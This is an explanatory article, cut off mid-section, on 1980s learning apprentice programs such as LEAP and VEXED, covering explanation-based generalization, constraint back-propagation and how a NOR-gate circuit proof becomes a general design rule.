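# Learning apprentice systems: programs that generalize from an expert's explained actions

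## What a learning apprentice is and what it needs

A learning apprentice is a program that helps an expert with ordinary work and learns new rules by observing and analysing the expert's steps. Researchers built the first ones in the mid-1980s, for work such as designing circuits, planning how to manufacture a product and diagnosing patients. Each program began with some knowledge of its field. When the expert took a step the program had no rule for, the program searched that knowledge for an explanation of why the step would achieve its purpose. If it found one, it turned the explanation into a general rule and saved it for later problems.

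### Rules written by hand

The idea of a learning apprentice grew out of a difficulty with expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow task. Most of them held their knowledge as if-then rules, each giving a conclusion to draw or an action to take when all its conditions are true. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced one from MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections. Under this rule, if a culture comes from the blood, the organism in it is rod-shaped and gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), and the patient has weakened defences, there is suggestive evidence that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with a weight of 0.6 on a scale where 1.0 means certainty. MYCIN chained such rules backwards, starting from a possible conclusion, looking up the rules that would establish it, and checking their conditions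 against the patient's data or further rules.

Somebody first had to get the rules out of the expert. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders, knowledge engineers (specialists who encode an expert's knowledge for a program) went through 100 cases with one lung physiologist and extracted 55 rules, which no medical textbook contained. The gaps and wrong diagnoses they found in the process at times surprised and frustrated the physiologist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert roughly 90% to 100% of the time. Building it took under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering, which is little work, but PUFF was a small system. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert knows "more than he is aware of knowing", and that uncovering the rest takes painstaking analysis of many specific problems, by a second person or sometimes by the expert alone. He already called acquiring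 domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem".

Larger tasks take far more work. R1 was a program that checked and completed customers' orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported that the first prototype had about 750 rules in early 1980 and the working product had about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years. Nearly half of the rules added after the prototype refined knowledge the program already had, and most of the others covered new types of computer or extra duties. Bobrow and colleagues also warned that experts cannot be their own knowledge engineers, and advised watching experts solve real problems rather than asking them to describe how they do it.

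This difficulty is usually called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, meaning the great effort needed to write down enough correct expert knowledge for a program to perform well. *Knowledge Acquisition*, an overview on the website of Tom Gruber, who did doctoral research on the problem, gives it as the main reason knowledge-based systems never became ubiquitous.

### Learning while the expert works

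Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985), in *LEAP*, proposed learning apprentices as a way around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. They defined these as interactive, knowledge-based consultants that take in new knowledge by "observing and analyzing the problem-solving steps" that users contribute "through their normal use of the system". Most of the novelty was in learning from normal use.

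Earlier programs had taken over part of the knowledge engineer's job. TEIRESIAS, an addition to MYCIN, helped an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis trace the reasoning back to the point where it went wrong, but the expert still had to put the correction into words. META-DENDRAL used a collection of measurements on known molecules to infer rules about how molecules break apart. An apprentice in the 1985 sense gets its examples while the expert works on a problem that needed solving anyway, so it has no separate training mode and no prepared collection.

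Much expert work comes in steps that suit this arrangement. Someone planning a dinner, for example, splits the job into choosing a menu, buying the food and cooking it, and may then split each of those again. Solving a problem by splitting it into simpler subproblems is called problem reduction. A program can record a single split and turn it into a rule of the form "to solve a problem of this kind, solve these simpler ones". LEAP's rules for circuits and the manufacturing rules of a later program, DISCIPLE, both have this form.

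### From one example to a rule

A recorded step is a single example, and a program could generalize from it in endless ways. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a method for choosing a defensible generalization. The method relies on a domain theory, meaning the facts and inference rules about a field that the program holds before it learns. The program uses this theory to build an explanation, which in this literature is a kind of proof. For an apprentice, the explanation is a chain of inferences from the domain theory showing that an action achieves a goal.

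One of their examples is a box on an end table. The program has to learn to recognize when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a definition: stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than y, or if y is not fragile. Its domain theory adds a few facts:

- The weight of an object is its volume times its density.
- One object is lighter than another if its weight is less.
- An end table weighs 5, by default.

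The example is a red box with volume 1 and density 0.1, standing safely on a blue end table. The description also includes who owns each object.

**Explain.** The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, and the stacking is safe.

The proof did not use the colours or the owners, so the program drops them. It keeps the volume and density of the box and the fact that the object underneath is an end table.

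**Replace constants by variables.** The particular box becomes any object x, the particular table any object y, and the numbers 1 and 0.1 become any volume v and density d. The result is a rule:

If x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d < 5, then it is safe to stack x on y.

The last step has to produce the condition v × d < 5, which appears nowhere in the example. The proof contains only the comparison 0.1 < 5. To get the general condition, the program traces the goal back through the proof, one inference at a time, and works out what has to be true for each inference to go through. It replaces the 0.1 with a product because that number came from a multiplication, but it keeps the 5, which came from a rule that gives every end table the same weight. Mitchell and colleagues point out that several earlier programs had simply replaced constants with variables throughout,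 and that the stacking example shows why this can go wrong.

The program started with a definition of safe stacking and learned a rule from it that is easier to check. The descriptions of objects list volume and density but have no entry for "lighter than". The method therefore takes one more input, a requirement that the learned rule use only features that are easy to check. Without that requirement, the original definition would count as the answer, and there would be nothing to learn. The new rule is also narrower than the definition. It covers only end tables, and it leaves out sturdy supports because this proof relied on weight.

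### Comparing many examples instead

Similarity-based learning, the older approach, collects many examples of a concept and looks for the features they have in common. Ellman (1987) explains in *Explanation-Based Learning* that no such method can determine from the examples alone which of the generalizations that fit them is right, so the learner needs a bias, a prior reason to prefer one to another. Often the bias is just a restricted vocabulary for describing things, which is hard to inspect. Explanation-based learning uses the domain theory as its bias, which a human expert can read and judge before the program processes any examples.

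The difference in the number of examples can be large. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, gives a formula for how many are enough. Suppose a learner chooses among |H| possible rules and keeps one that fits all of m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln |H|).

If the rules are simple combinations of n yes-or-no features, |H| is 3ⁿ, because a rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it. For ten features, an error limit of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 140 examples. One expert might take a very long time to produce 140 comparable steps.

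A learner that compares examples can keep track of how much they leave open. The version space method represents all the rules consistent with the examples so far by two bounds, the most specific (lower) and the most general (upper). For example, if a learner with no theory of weight sees a red box standing safely on an end table, its lower bound is "a red box on an end table" and its upper bound is "anything on anything". A green box standing safely on an end table raises the lower bound to "a box on an end table". If a green anvil then breaks the end table, the upper bound has to exclude anvils while still covering both boxes, so it narrows to "a box on anything". These examples don't establish whether the end table matters, and an example with a different support would help to decide.

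Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by first generalizing each example by explanation, then using the result to move the bounds, which narrows the version space faster. The combined method still makes generalizations that it cannot justify. DISCIPLE later used version spaces to hold rules that its theory could not determine.

### What the theory has to supply

Explanation-based generalization is meant to produce a justified rule from one example, where "justified" means that the rule follows from the domain theory. If the theory is wrong, the rule is wrong too. Suppose a flimsy end table weighs only 2. The theory's default weight for an end table is 5, so the learned rule classifies an object of weight 4 as safe to stack on it, even though the object is heavier than the table. If the program also has the table's volume and density, it can derive two different weights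 for the table.

More often, the theory contains too little. Mitchell and colleagues thought circuit design and chess had strong enough theories for the method, but considered it unrealistic to expect such theories for most real-world tasks. No economic theory can prove why a given share doubled in a year, though even a weak one suggests that the company's cash matters and its president's middle initial does not. Chess has a different problem, because its rules determine in principle whether any move is good, but proving it would usually take far too much computation. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987) treated weak theories as the normal case in *DISCIPLE-1*. Their program deliberately over-generalized, then asked its user questions to get the missing knowledge.

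Researchers also disagree about whether the method produces new knowledge at all. Dietterich compares two definitions of knowledge. Under the first, a program knows everything it could deduce given unlimited time, so a program with the rules of chess already knows the perfect strategy and learns nothing by explaining examples. Under the second, a program knows only what it has stored or can compute within a fixed time, so the new rule counts as learning. Mitchell and colleagues grant that their method only derives consequences of the existing theory, but reply that this is hardly trivial for chess. In practice, an apprentice using only this method cannot learn a rule that does not follow from its theory, however often the expert demonstrates it.

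A learning apprentice does not remove the bottleneck entirely, because somebody still has to write the domain theory. The approach assumes that writing the theory is much less work than writing every useful rule that follows from it, just as the rules of chess are far shorter than any account of how to play well.

### The main systems and two questions about them

Explanation-based learning is older than the apprentices. Ellman traces part of it to STRIPS, a 1972 robot-planning program that generalized its own plans, and counts Gerald DeJong and Tom Mitchell among the first to develop it as a way of learning, in the early 1980s. The apprentices followed in 1985, when Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg were developing LEAP for circuit design at Rutgers University. At the University of Illinois, Segre and DeJong (1985) described in *Explanation-based manipulator learning* how a robot system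 could learn to plan by observation. Segre's thesis, *Explanation-Based Learning of Generalized Robot Assembly Plans*, presents the resulting program, ARMS, as a first step towards a learning apprentice for manufacturing. DeJong and Mooney (1986), also of the Illinois group, argued in *Explanation-Based Learning* that the Rutgers account of the method missed some aspects of their own systems.

Stanford's work, which produced ODYSSEUS for medical diagnosis, also dates from 1985. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, applied the term "learning apprentice" to PRODIGY, a general-purpose problem solver, and cautioned that learned rules can become so complex that using them takes a lot of computation. DISCIPLE lasted longest. It began in Paris and Bucharest in 1987, with loudspeaker manufacture as its first field, and later moved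 with Tecuci to George Mason University in Virginia. Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues (2005), in *The Disciple–RKF Learning and Reasoning Agent*, were still working on a program that an expert could teach much as one teaches a human apprentice.

A learning apprentice may not capture what the expert intended, because an explanation shows that an action achieves a goal, but the expert may have had another reason for it. Ellman's survey illustrates this with the card game hearts, in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. The leader has played the eight, and the teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that the seven is the highest heart sure to lose the trick, and that it is wise to get rid of high cards early. The student concludes that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the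 highest legal card guaranteed to lose it. This rule is sensible, but the teacher may not have been using it.

The other question is where the programs failed because the expert's reasons lay outside the theory. Perhaps the teacher played the seven after noticing a habit in an opponent. A student whose theory covers only the rules and the scoring cannot arrive at that reason, and may find another explanation that happens to fit, or none.

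## How LEAP collected examples from designers at work

LEAP collected its examples through VEXED, an interactive program for designing digital circuits that the same Rutgers group was building. The name is short for "VLSI expert editor", where VLSI (very-large-scale integration) means putting a great many transistors on one chip. In September 1983, Steinberg proposed in *A Knowledge Based Approach to VLSI CAD* that VEXED run in the background of a graphical circuit editor and offer advice, much as a human expert might while watching over a designer's shoulder. VEXED might need several thousand if-then rules to perform well, and the group hoped it could acquire rules itself by recording what designers did when they ignored its advice. LEAP grew out of that idea.

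### A session with VEXED

Mitchell, Steinberg and Shulman (1985), in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Design*, described a prototype of VEXED and what they learned from experimenting with it. Two years later, Steinberg published a walk-through of a fuller version. VEXED treats a circuit as a set of modules, each a single component or a group of components that the designer thinks of as one block. Each of its implementation rules gives one correct, but not necessarily good, way to build some kind of module out of smaller ones. The rules contain no advice on which correct way to choose.

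The walk-through covers a one-bit cell of a content-addressable memory, which a computer searches by value instead of by location. The cell has to store a bit and later signal whether another bit matches it.

1. The designer enters a specification. It lists the inputs and outputs, and requires the output to show whether the bit on the "match" input equals the last bit that arrived while the "load" signal was high.
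2. VEXED keeps an agenda of modules that still need work. At first it holds a single task, implementing the whole cell, and the designer selects it.
3. VEXED compares the module with the conditions of its rules and lists the ones that apply. For this cell there are eight.
4. The designer picks a rule. Here it is one that applies when an output depends on an earlier input, and it builds the module from a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that uses it.
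5. VEXED carries out the rule. It replaces the cell with a memory and a comparison module, connects them, writes a specification for each and adds both to the agenda.

The cycle repeats until only basic components remain. After each step, a subsystem called CRITTER works out the consequences for the rest of the circuit. It reasons backwards from a module's required output to the properties its inputs must have, and forwards from the properties of its inputs to its output.

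At the fourth step, the designer can also reject every suggestion and draw the circuit by hand. Only this choice, an override, gives LEAP a training example.

### What an override records

Each example has three parts:

- the function the module has to perform
- the known properties of its input signals
- the circuit the designer drew

Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, give a small example from Mahadevan's work on LEAP's learning method. The function is "(a or b) and (c or d)". The obvious circuit has two OR gates feeding an AND gate. The expert's circuit amounts to three NOR gates, each of which outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are false. One gate combines a with b, another combines c with d, and the third combines their outputs.

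The input properties matter because a circuit may work for some input signals but not others. Steinberg's 1983 report describes a computer terminal circuit that looks up the shape of each character in a read-only memory. The memory needs its input to stay steady for at least 500 nanoseconds, but each incoming character is steady for only 300, so the circuit includes a latch to hold it. If the characters stayed steady for long enough, the latch would be unnecessary. A program given only the function and the finished circuit could not determine what the latch was for.

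Learning only from overrides avoids duplicate rules, because when a designer accepts a suggestion, the program already has the rule behind it. This approach also suits an unfinished program. In 1987 VEXED had about 50 rules, which covered most of the standard techniques for Boolean functions in NMOS, a chip technology of the time. Steinberg estimated that a version useful to real designers would need fewer than 1,000, well below the 1983 figure. He also argued that covering 90% of the steps in a range of designs probably takes far fewer rules than covering all of them. Designers could therefore start using the program early and do by hand the remaining steps, which are the ones it needs to learn.

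Recording single steps also avoids the credit-assignment problem, which is finding the step in a long solution that caused its success or failure. If LEAP recorded only finished circuits, it would have to work out which of perhaps twenty decisions made a circuit succeed. An override comes with its own specification, so the program can check that one step against it and ignore the rest of the design. This works because an implementation rule only has to be correct. A single step doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it was a good choice, since that can depend on everything around it.

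### What happened when students used VEXED

Students in a VLSI design class at Rutgers tried VEXED for a homework assignment. About ten teams, mostly pairs, each designed one of three small circuits. One was a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, and the others were about the same size. The students did not use LEAP, because its first version was still "almost completed" in 1987.

The experiment tested a division of labour between VEXED and its user. VEXED kept track of the unfinished modules, found the rules that applied and worked out the consequences of each step. The user decided which module to work on and which rule to use. Steinberg reasoned that computers are good at completeness and consistency, and people at strategy.

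About half the students came from electrical engineering and had no background in AI. They had to write specifications in an unfamiliar language that resembled Lisp, with no more help than the course gave for any other design tool. Nearly all finished, and bugs in VEXED stopped the few who did not.

But some of their circuits were "wildly sub-optimal", with many more transistors than necessary. Steinberg attributed this partly to inexperience. The students also complained that they could not work out what the rules did, even though each rule came with a description and some advice on when to use it. But even Steinberg, who was a better designer and knew the rules well, had to think very hard to get a good circuit out of VEXED. The program showed how earlier decisions limited the present choice, but not how each option would limit later ones.

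VEXED could in principle have tried every option and reported the effects. But for a full adder of about 20 modules, working out the consequences of one step took five to ten minutes on a Xerox workstation. At that rate, comparing eight options, as in the memory cell, would have taken roughly an hour of computing before each decision.

Steinberg attributed the difficulty to VEXED's leaving strategy to the user. The program had no representation of the user's goals or plans, so it could not help the user choose. LEAP's examples also lack this information. If a designer picks a larger circuit for one module because it will simplify the next one, the example records the function, input properties and circuit, but not the plan.

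### What an override can mean

LEAP treats an override as a sign that a rule is missing, but Steinberg's 1983 report already describes a less clear case. The task is to convert a parallel signal, whose bits arrive together, into a serial one, whose bits arrive one after another. VEXED suggests a shift register from its library, and the designer ignores the suggestion and draws a different circuit. VEXED has no rule for that circuit, so in one sense knowledge is missing. But the shift register was also a correct solution, and the designer may have preferred the other circuit, perhaps because it was smaller or faster.

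The designer may also have made a mistake. Or, as the students' complaints suggest, the designer may have misread the list and drawn by hand what one of the suggested rules would have built. The program cannot distinguish between these cases.

Some of them can be told apart afterwards. Under the 1983 plan, the program would verify that the new circuit performed the required function before forming a rule, which should catch many outright errors. Comparing the circuit with those the suggested rules would have built could catch duplicates. Neither check separates a new technique from a preference, and both would pass a circuit that works but wastes transistors.

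This ambiguity does limited harm when LEAP learns implementation rules, because it can store any correct circuit as another option, whatever the designer's reason for drawing it. The ambiguity matters more when the program has to recommend one option over another. *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, 1993) describes a later version of LEAP that also learned control rules for ranking the alternatives, and these rules depend on explaining why one correct circuit is better than another.

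VEXED let designers undo decisions they regretted, but the undo command worked chronologically and returned the whole circuit to an earlier state. To remove one bad step, a designer also had to discard every good step after it. An undo would therefore give the program evidence of a mistake without identifying the bad step, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

### Steps of the wrong size

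Each of VEXED's rules covers a small design step, but a designer working by hand can draw as much as they like at once. To design a serial-to-parallel converter in steps the size of VEXED's rules, a designer would first choose a shift register, which is a row of one-bit memories that pass their contents along. They would then choose a design for the one-bit memory, and finally build that from transistors. Someone who has built many converters might draw the transistors straight away, which would give LEAP one large example instead of three small ones.

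Even if the rule from the large example were correct, it could be of little use, because it would apply only when somebody needed a converter. A rule for building a one-bit memory could help with many circuits, including the cell in Steinberg's walk-through. The converter rule might not even cover converters of other lengths. Dietterich and colleagues report that a similar program by Ellman learned from a four-stage shift register but could not extend the result to registers with an arbitrary number of stages, because its proof was not general enough.

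Large steps are also harder to verify. When a designer works in small steps, each intermediate module has its own specification, and the program can check one level at a time. If the designer goes straight to transistors, the program has to prove all at once that the whole network does what a converter should. CRITTER worked by substituting symbols, which produced very large expressions that it then had to simplify, so it could need a lot of computation to check a big circuit drawn in one step, or be unable to check it at all. LEAP could have required designers to work in smaller steps, but an apprentice was attractive because it learned from normal use.

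Some design moves cannot be expressed as a VEXED step of any size. If one module sends out serial data and the next needs it in parallel, a designer can insert a converter between them. This repairs a conflict between the two modules rather than implementing either one. Steinberg listed it in 1987 among the operations VEXED still lacked, along with rewriting a complicated Boolean expression in a standard form before building anything. He thought the group could add such operations. An apprentice that records only how designers implement single modules would miss much of their skill at these moves.

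### The thousand designers

Mitchell and colleagues envisioned collecting examples from far more people than one class. If a thousand designers used LEAP, the program could pool what it learned from all of them and might have a broader range of techniques than any one designer. Pooling is fairly safe for implementation rules, because a correct circuit remains correct whoever drew it, provided the designers use the same chip technology. Preferences would be harder to pool, since one designer may care most about speed and another about size.

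Nobody seems to have used LEAP to collect examples from designers at work. Dietterich and colleagues expected LEAP to be the precursor of a generation of apprentices, but VEXED's reported users in 1987 were the student teams, working without LEAP. Mahadevan later compared the rules LEAP learned with a hand-written knowledge base for Boolean circuits, and found that LEAP could learn a significant part of it. This is good evidence that the learning method can replace some hand-written rules, but much weaker evidence about the supply of examples, which depends on how often working designers override the program and how large their steps are when they do.

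A pool that size would also have made it harder to choose a rule from VEXED's list, which was already the part students found hardest. With only about 50 rules, the program offered eight ways to build a one-bit memory cell. Steinberg expected VEXED to still find the applicable rules quickly as the number of rules grew, because it indexed them, but designers would have to read longer lists. A designer who could not find the right rule in the list would probably draw the circuit by hand, and LEAP would then treat the rule as missing.

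## How LEAP turned one circuit into a general rule

An override gives LEAP a function, some input signals and a circuit. In Mitchell and colleagues' method, LEAP generalizes from these because storing them unchanged would help only a designer who needed the same function with the same kind of signals. It first works out which other input signals the circuit would accept, and then which other functions the same design could compute. The 1985 example is the circuit of three NOR gates.

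### The gates and the circuit

A logic gate is a small circuit whose inputs and output each have one of two values, true or false. A NOT gate, or inverter, has one input and outputs the opposite value. The other gates in this example have two inputs:

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | x NOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | false |
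| true | true | true | true | false |

The NOR column is the opposite of the OR column, so "x NOR y" means the same as "NOT (x OR y)".

In the designer's circuit for (a OR b) AND (c OR d), gate 1 takes inputs a and b and outputs p, gate 2 takes c and d and outputs q, and gate 3 takes p and q.

Suppose a and d are true, while b and c are false. The module should output "true", because each pair contains a true input. Gate 1 outputs "false" because a is true, and gate 2 outputs "false" because d is true. Gate 3 then has two false inputs, so it outputs "true".

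### Which input signals the circuit accepts

In a real circuit, the inputs are voltages that change over time, and a gate works only if they meet its operating conditions. The NOR gate in this example has three:

- Both inputs carry Boolean values (true or false), as opposed to numbers or characters.
- Both use positive logic, in which the high voltage stands for "true".
- Both are steady at the same time for at least 3 nanoseconds.

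These conditions came from the decision to use NOR gates, not from the designer's specification. *CRITTER system*, a Rutgers account of the program that did VEXED's checking, describes such constraints as side effects of implementation choices. CRITTER checked them along with the user's requirements.

Gates 1 and 2 place conditions on the inputs a, b, c and d, but gate 3 places conditions on p and q, which are wires inside the circuit. The "if" part of a rule cannot refer to those wires, because VEXED has to test the rule before anything inside the module exists. LEAP therefore uses constraint back-propagation to translate the conditions on p and q into conditions on the four inputs. It takes a requirement at one point in the circuit and works backward, one component at a time, to find what the earlier signals must be like to meet it.

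Two of gate 3's conditions are easy to translate. A working NOR gate always outputs a Boolean value in positive logic, so p and q meet these conditions whenever gates 1 and 2 work.

The timing condition takes some algebra. Assume for simplicity that a gate's output is steady for as long as both its inputs are, but starts and ends later by a fixed delay t. Then:

start(p) = max(start(a), start(b)) + t

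end(p) = min(end(a), end(b)) + t

The same formulas give q from c and d. Gate 3 needs p and q to overlap by at least 3 nanoseconds:

min(end(p), end(q)) − max(start(p), start(q)) ≥ 3

Substituting the formulas for p and q gives:

[min(end(a), end(b), end(c), end(d)) + t] − [max(start(a), start(b), start(c), start(d)) + t] ≥ 3

The delay cancels:

min(end(a), end(b), end(c), end(d)) − max(start(a), start(b), start(c), start(d)) ≥ 3

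All four inputs must therefore be steady at the same time for at least 3 nanoseconds. This also meets the requirements of gates 1 and 2, because each pair of inputs is steady whenever all four are.

Checking only gates 1 and 2 would not have been enough. Suppose a and b are steady from 0 to 10 nanoseconds, and c and d from 20 to 30. Gates 1 and 2 both work, but p ends before q begins, so gate 3 never receives them together.

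LEAP can now discard most details of the designer's signals. For example, a and b might have been steady from 0 to 100 nanoseconds and c and d from 20 to 120, an overlap of 80. LEAP doesn't need to keep the starting times, the durations, the 77 nanoseconds to spare, the names of the signals or the components they came from.

### Proving that the circuit works

To generalize the function, LEAP first proves that the designer's circuit computes it, then generalizes this proof, which serves as the explanation. Mahadevan (1985) named the method after the proof step in the paper *Verification-Based Learning*.

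The proof starts with what each gate does:

p = NOT (a OR b)

q = NOT (c OR d)

output = NOT (p OR q)

Putting the first two lines into the third gives the function of the whole circuit:

output = NOT (NOT (a OR b) OR NOT (c OR d))

Two laws of Boolean algebra connect this to the specification, although it looks nothing like it. De Morgan's law is that NOT (x OR y) equals (NOT x) AND (NOT y). For example, "it is false that it rained or snowed" means the same as "it did not rain and it did not snow". The law of double negation is that NOT NOT x equals x.

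| Line | Expression | How LEAP gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT (NOT (a OR b) OR NOT (c OR d)) | the function of the circuit |
| 2 | (NOT NOT (a OR b)) AND (NOT NOT (c OR d)) | De Morgan's law, with x = NOT (a OR b) and y = NOT (c OR d) |
| 3 | (a OR b) AND (NOT NOT (c OR d)) | remove the double negation on the left |
| 4 | (a OR b) AND (c OR d) | remove the double negation on the right |

Line 4 is the specification, so the circuit is correct.

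### Running the proof backwards

Replacing a, b, c and d with variables would give LEAP a correct rule for any function of the form (w OR x) AND (y OR z), but the proof supports a much broader one. To find it, LEAP traces the goal back through the proof, as in the stacking example, and at each line keeps only the structure that the next step needed. In the table below, F and G stand for expressions that the proof has not restricted.

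| Line | General form | Why it needs this form |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | F AND G | the generalized specification |
| 3 | F AND (NOT NOT G) | removing a double negation on the right has to give line 4 |
| 2 | (NOT NOT F) AND (NOT NOT G) | removing a double negation on the left has to give line 3 |
| 1 | NOT (NOT F OR NOT G) | De Morgan's law has to give line 2 |

The AND stays because De Morgan's law always produces one. The two ORs in the specification disappear, because no step of the proof looked inside "a OR b" or "c OR d". Dietterich and colleagues describe the result as a refinement rule that links a general goal to general subgoals. Here it is:

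A module can compute F AND G, where F and G are any two Boolean functions, by using a NOR gate to combine the outputs of two other modules, one that computes NOT F and one that computes NOT G.

The designer drew three gates, but the rule specifies only one and leaves two smaller problems for VEXED's agenda. In the original circuit, F was "a OR b", so a single NOR gate could compute NOT F. For other functions, the new modules may take more work. But designers can always build them in principle, because NOR gates alone can compute any logical function, as the software company SAS notes in a worked example.

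The rule covers far more than the one circuit the designer demonstrated. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so even if F uses only a and b, and G uses only c and d, the rule covers 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. F and G can also have more inputs, or share some.

The timing calculation assumed that gates 1 and 2 were NOR gates, so it no longer quite fits a rule this broad. The rule now fixes only gate 3, so the firm requirement is that the signals reaching that gate are Boolean, use positive logic and overlap by 3 nanoseconds. VEXED can handle this because a rule gives each new module only an initial specification, and constraint propagation adds to it as the design proceeds (Steinberg, 1987). Once a designer has chosen components for NOT F and NOT G, CRITTER can propagate gate 3's requirement back through them to the inputs.

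### Why the backward pass needs the example

Without the designer, it would have been difficult for LEAP to start from F AND G and apply the laws in reverse until it reached a circuit, because a backward step can have several results.

Dietterich and colleagues explain this with toy blocks. The goal is for nothing to sit on block C, and the action is to lift block x off block y. The weakest precondition is the least that has to be true beforehand for the action to achieve the goal. Here, either y is C or C was already clear, so a single action produces two alternative conditions.

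The same thing happens in the algebra. If the last step removed a double negation and left F AND G, the line before it could have been any of these:

- NOT NOT (F AND G)
- (NOT NOT F) AND G
- F AND (NOT NOT G)

If the last two steps both removed double negations, there are six possible starting points, even when F and G are treated as single units. Reversing De Morgan's law adds more.

Mahadevan found that in circuit design the weakest precondition was usually a list of alternatives like this, and too weak to be useful. He used the example to choose among them. The proof of the three-gate circuit contains bindings, which record what x and y stood for each time LEAP applied a law, and therefore which part of the expression changed. The last step removed a double negation from the right-hand side, so the backward pass puts one back there and ignores the other two places. Using the bindings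 this way gives each line exactly one predecessor.

This loses some generality. The expression NOT NOT (F AND G) also describes a real circuit, a NAND gate (which outputs the opposite of AND) followed by an inverter. The law of double negation is enough to prove that this circuit computes F AND G, but LEAP won't learn it until a designer draws one. This seems a sensible trade-off for an apprentice, because a circuit that an expert chose to draw is more likely to be useful than one picked from all the correct possibilities.

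The rule also depends on which proof LEAP finds. LEAP could have proved the same circuit correct by trying all 16 combinations of true and false for a, b, c and d. That proof is just as valid, but every line is about particular values of four particular inputs. Generalizing it would give a rule that covers only the designer's own function with the inputs renamed. LEAP gets the broad rule because its proof uses laws about whole expressions from its domain theory. Nothing in the designer's action favours one proof over the other.

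Back-propagation also needs a theory that a program can run in reverse. Bruce Porter and Dennis Kibler set out the requirements in a 1985 paper that Dietterich and colleagues review. The program needs a backward version of every step, an explicitly stated goal, and a language that can express every condition it meets on the way back. A language without "or", for instance, cannot express the precondition in the blocks example. Boolean algebra meets these requirements easily, since each law is an equation that works in both directions. A circuit simulator could show whether a circuit worked for a given set of signals, but a program would have great difficulty working backwards through the simulator if it were an arbitrary procedure.

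For such cases, Porter and Kibler proposed making variations of the teacher's example, running each one forwards and generalizing from those that succeed. With the NOR circuit, a program might try overlaps of 80, 10, 4 and 2 nanoseconds. Only the last would fail, which puts the limit somewhere between 2 and 4. This method needs no backward reasoning, but it gives an approximate condition, while back-propagation gives the exact one.

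### The integral of a sum

Mahadevan presented verification-based learning as a general strategy for learning how to split problems and also applied it to calculus. In the calculus example, an expert splits the integral of a sum into two integrals, for instance replacing ∫(x² + cos x) dx with ∫x² dx + ∫cos x dx.

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative, or rate of change, is the original. A program can therefore check the split by differentiating the expert's answer and seeing whether x² + cos x comes back:

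| Line | Expression | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d/dx (∫x² dx + ∫cos x dx) | the derivative of the expert's answer |
| 2 | d/dx ∫x² dx + d/dx ∫cos x dx | the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives |
| 3 | x² + d/dx ∫cos x dx | differentiating undoes integrating, on the left |
| 4 | x² + cos x | differentiating undoes integrating, on the right |

The backward pass starts from the bottom again, with f and g for the parts that the proof never examined:

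| Line | General form |
|---|---|
| 4 | f + g |
| 3 | f + d/dx ∫g dx |
| 2 | d/dx ∫f dx + d/dx ∫g dx |
| 1 | d/dx (∫f dx + ∫g dx) |

No step depended on the square or the cosine. The plus sign stays because the law used applies only to sums, just as the AND stayed in the circuit. The resulting rule is that one can integrate f + g by integrating f and g separately and adding the results. The procedure is the same as for the circuit, except that the domain theory is the laws of calculus instead of Boolean algebra.

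### What the rule guarantees

If the domain theory is right and the modules for NOT F and NOT G are correct, every circuit that VEXED builds with the learned rule will compute F AND G, because LEAP's rule is backed by a proof. The reliability of a hand-written rule depends on its author.

As with the end table's default weight, an error in the theory passes into the rule. If the factory's NOR gates actually need 4 nanoseconds of overlap, the rule will still apply to signals that overlap by 3.5. An output that drives too many other gates switches slowly, and if the theory has no condition about this, neither will any rule that LEAP proves from it.

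The proof also doesn't show that the design is a good choice. In standard NMOS, a two-input NOR gate takes three transistors and an inverter takes two. An OR gate is a NOR gate plus an inverter, so it takes five, and an AND gate also takes five. The obvious circuit for (a OR b) AND (c OR d), two OR gates and an AND gate, therefore needs 15 transistors, while the designer's needs nine.

Suppose another designer needs only x AND y. The learned rule applies, with F as x and G as y, and produces two inverters and a NOR gate. This circuit is correct, but it uses seven transistors where a plain AND gate would use five. The original design saved transistors because F and G were both ORs, and a single NOR gate computes the opposite of an OR. LEAP dropped the ORs from the rule because the proof of correctness did not depend on them.

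The calculus rule has the same weakness. The integral of exp(x²) + 2x² exp(x²) is x exp(x²), plus a constant. Splitting the sum is valid, but the program then has to integrate exp(x²) by itself, and no formula made of the usual functions can express that integral. The program therefore cannot finish a problem that was easy before the split.

Ellman explains that the builders of LEX-II, an earlier Rutgers program for solving integrals, gave it operators and the conditions under which it could "validly" apply each one. LEX-II then learned the usually narrower conditions under which it could "usefully" do so. LEAP's rule for F AND G includes only conditions for validity. To learn when the NOR design is worth using, LEAP would need a theory of costs as well as one of correctness.

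## Why an action works and why the expert chose it

LEAP's proof shows that three NOR gates compute (a OR b) AND (c OR d). LEAP could just as well prove that two OR gates and an AND gate compute it. The proof therefore shows that the designer's choice was permissible, but not why they chose one circuit over the other. Something made the NOR circuit seem better for this job than the alternatives the designer had in mind.

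### Two kinds of rule

The version of LEAP that Mahadevan described in 1993 used implementation rules for what is correct and separate control rules for what is preferable.

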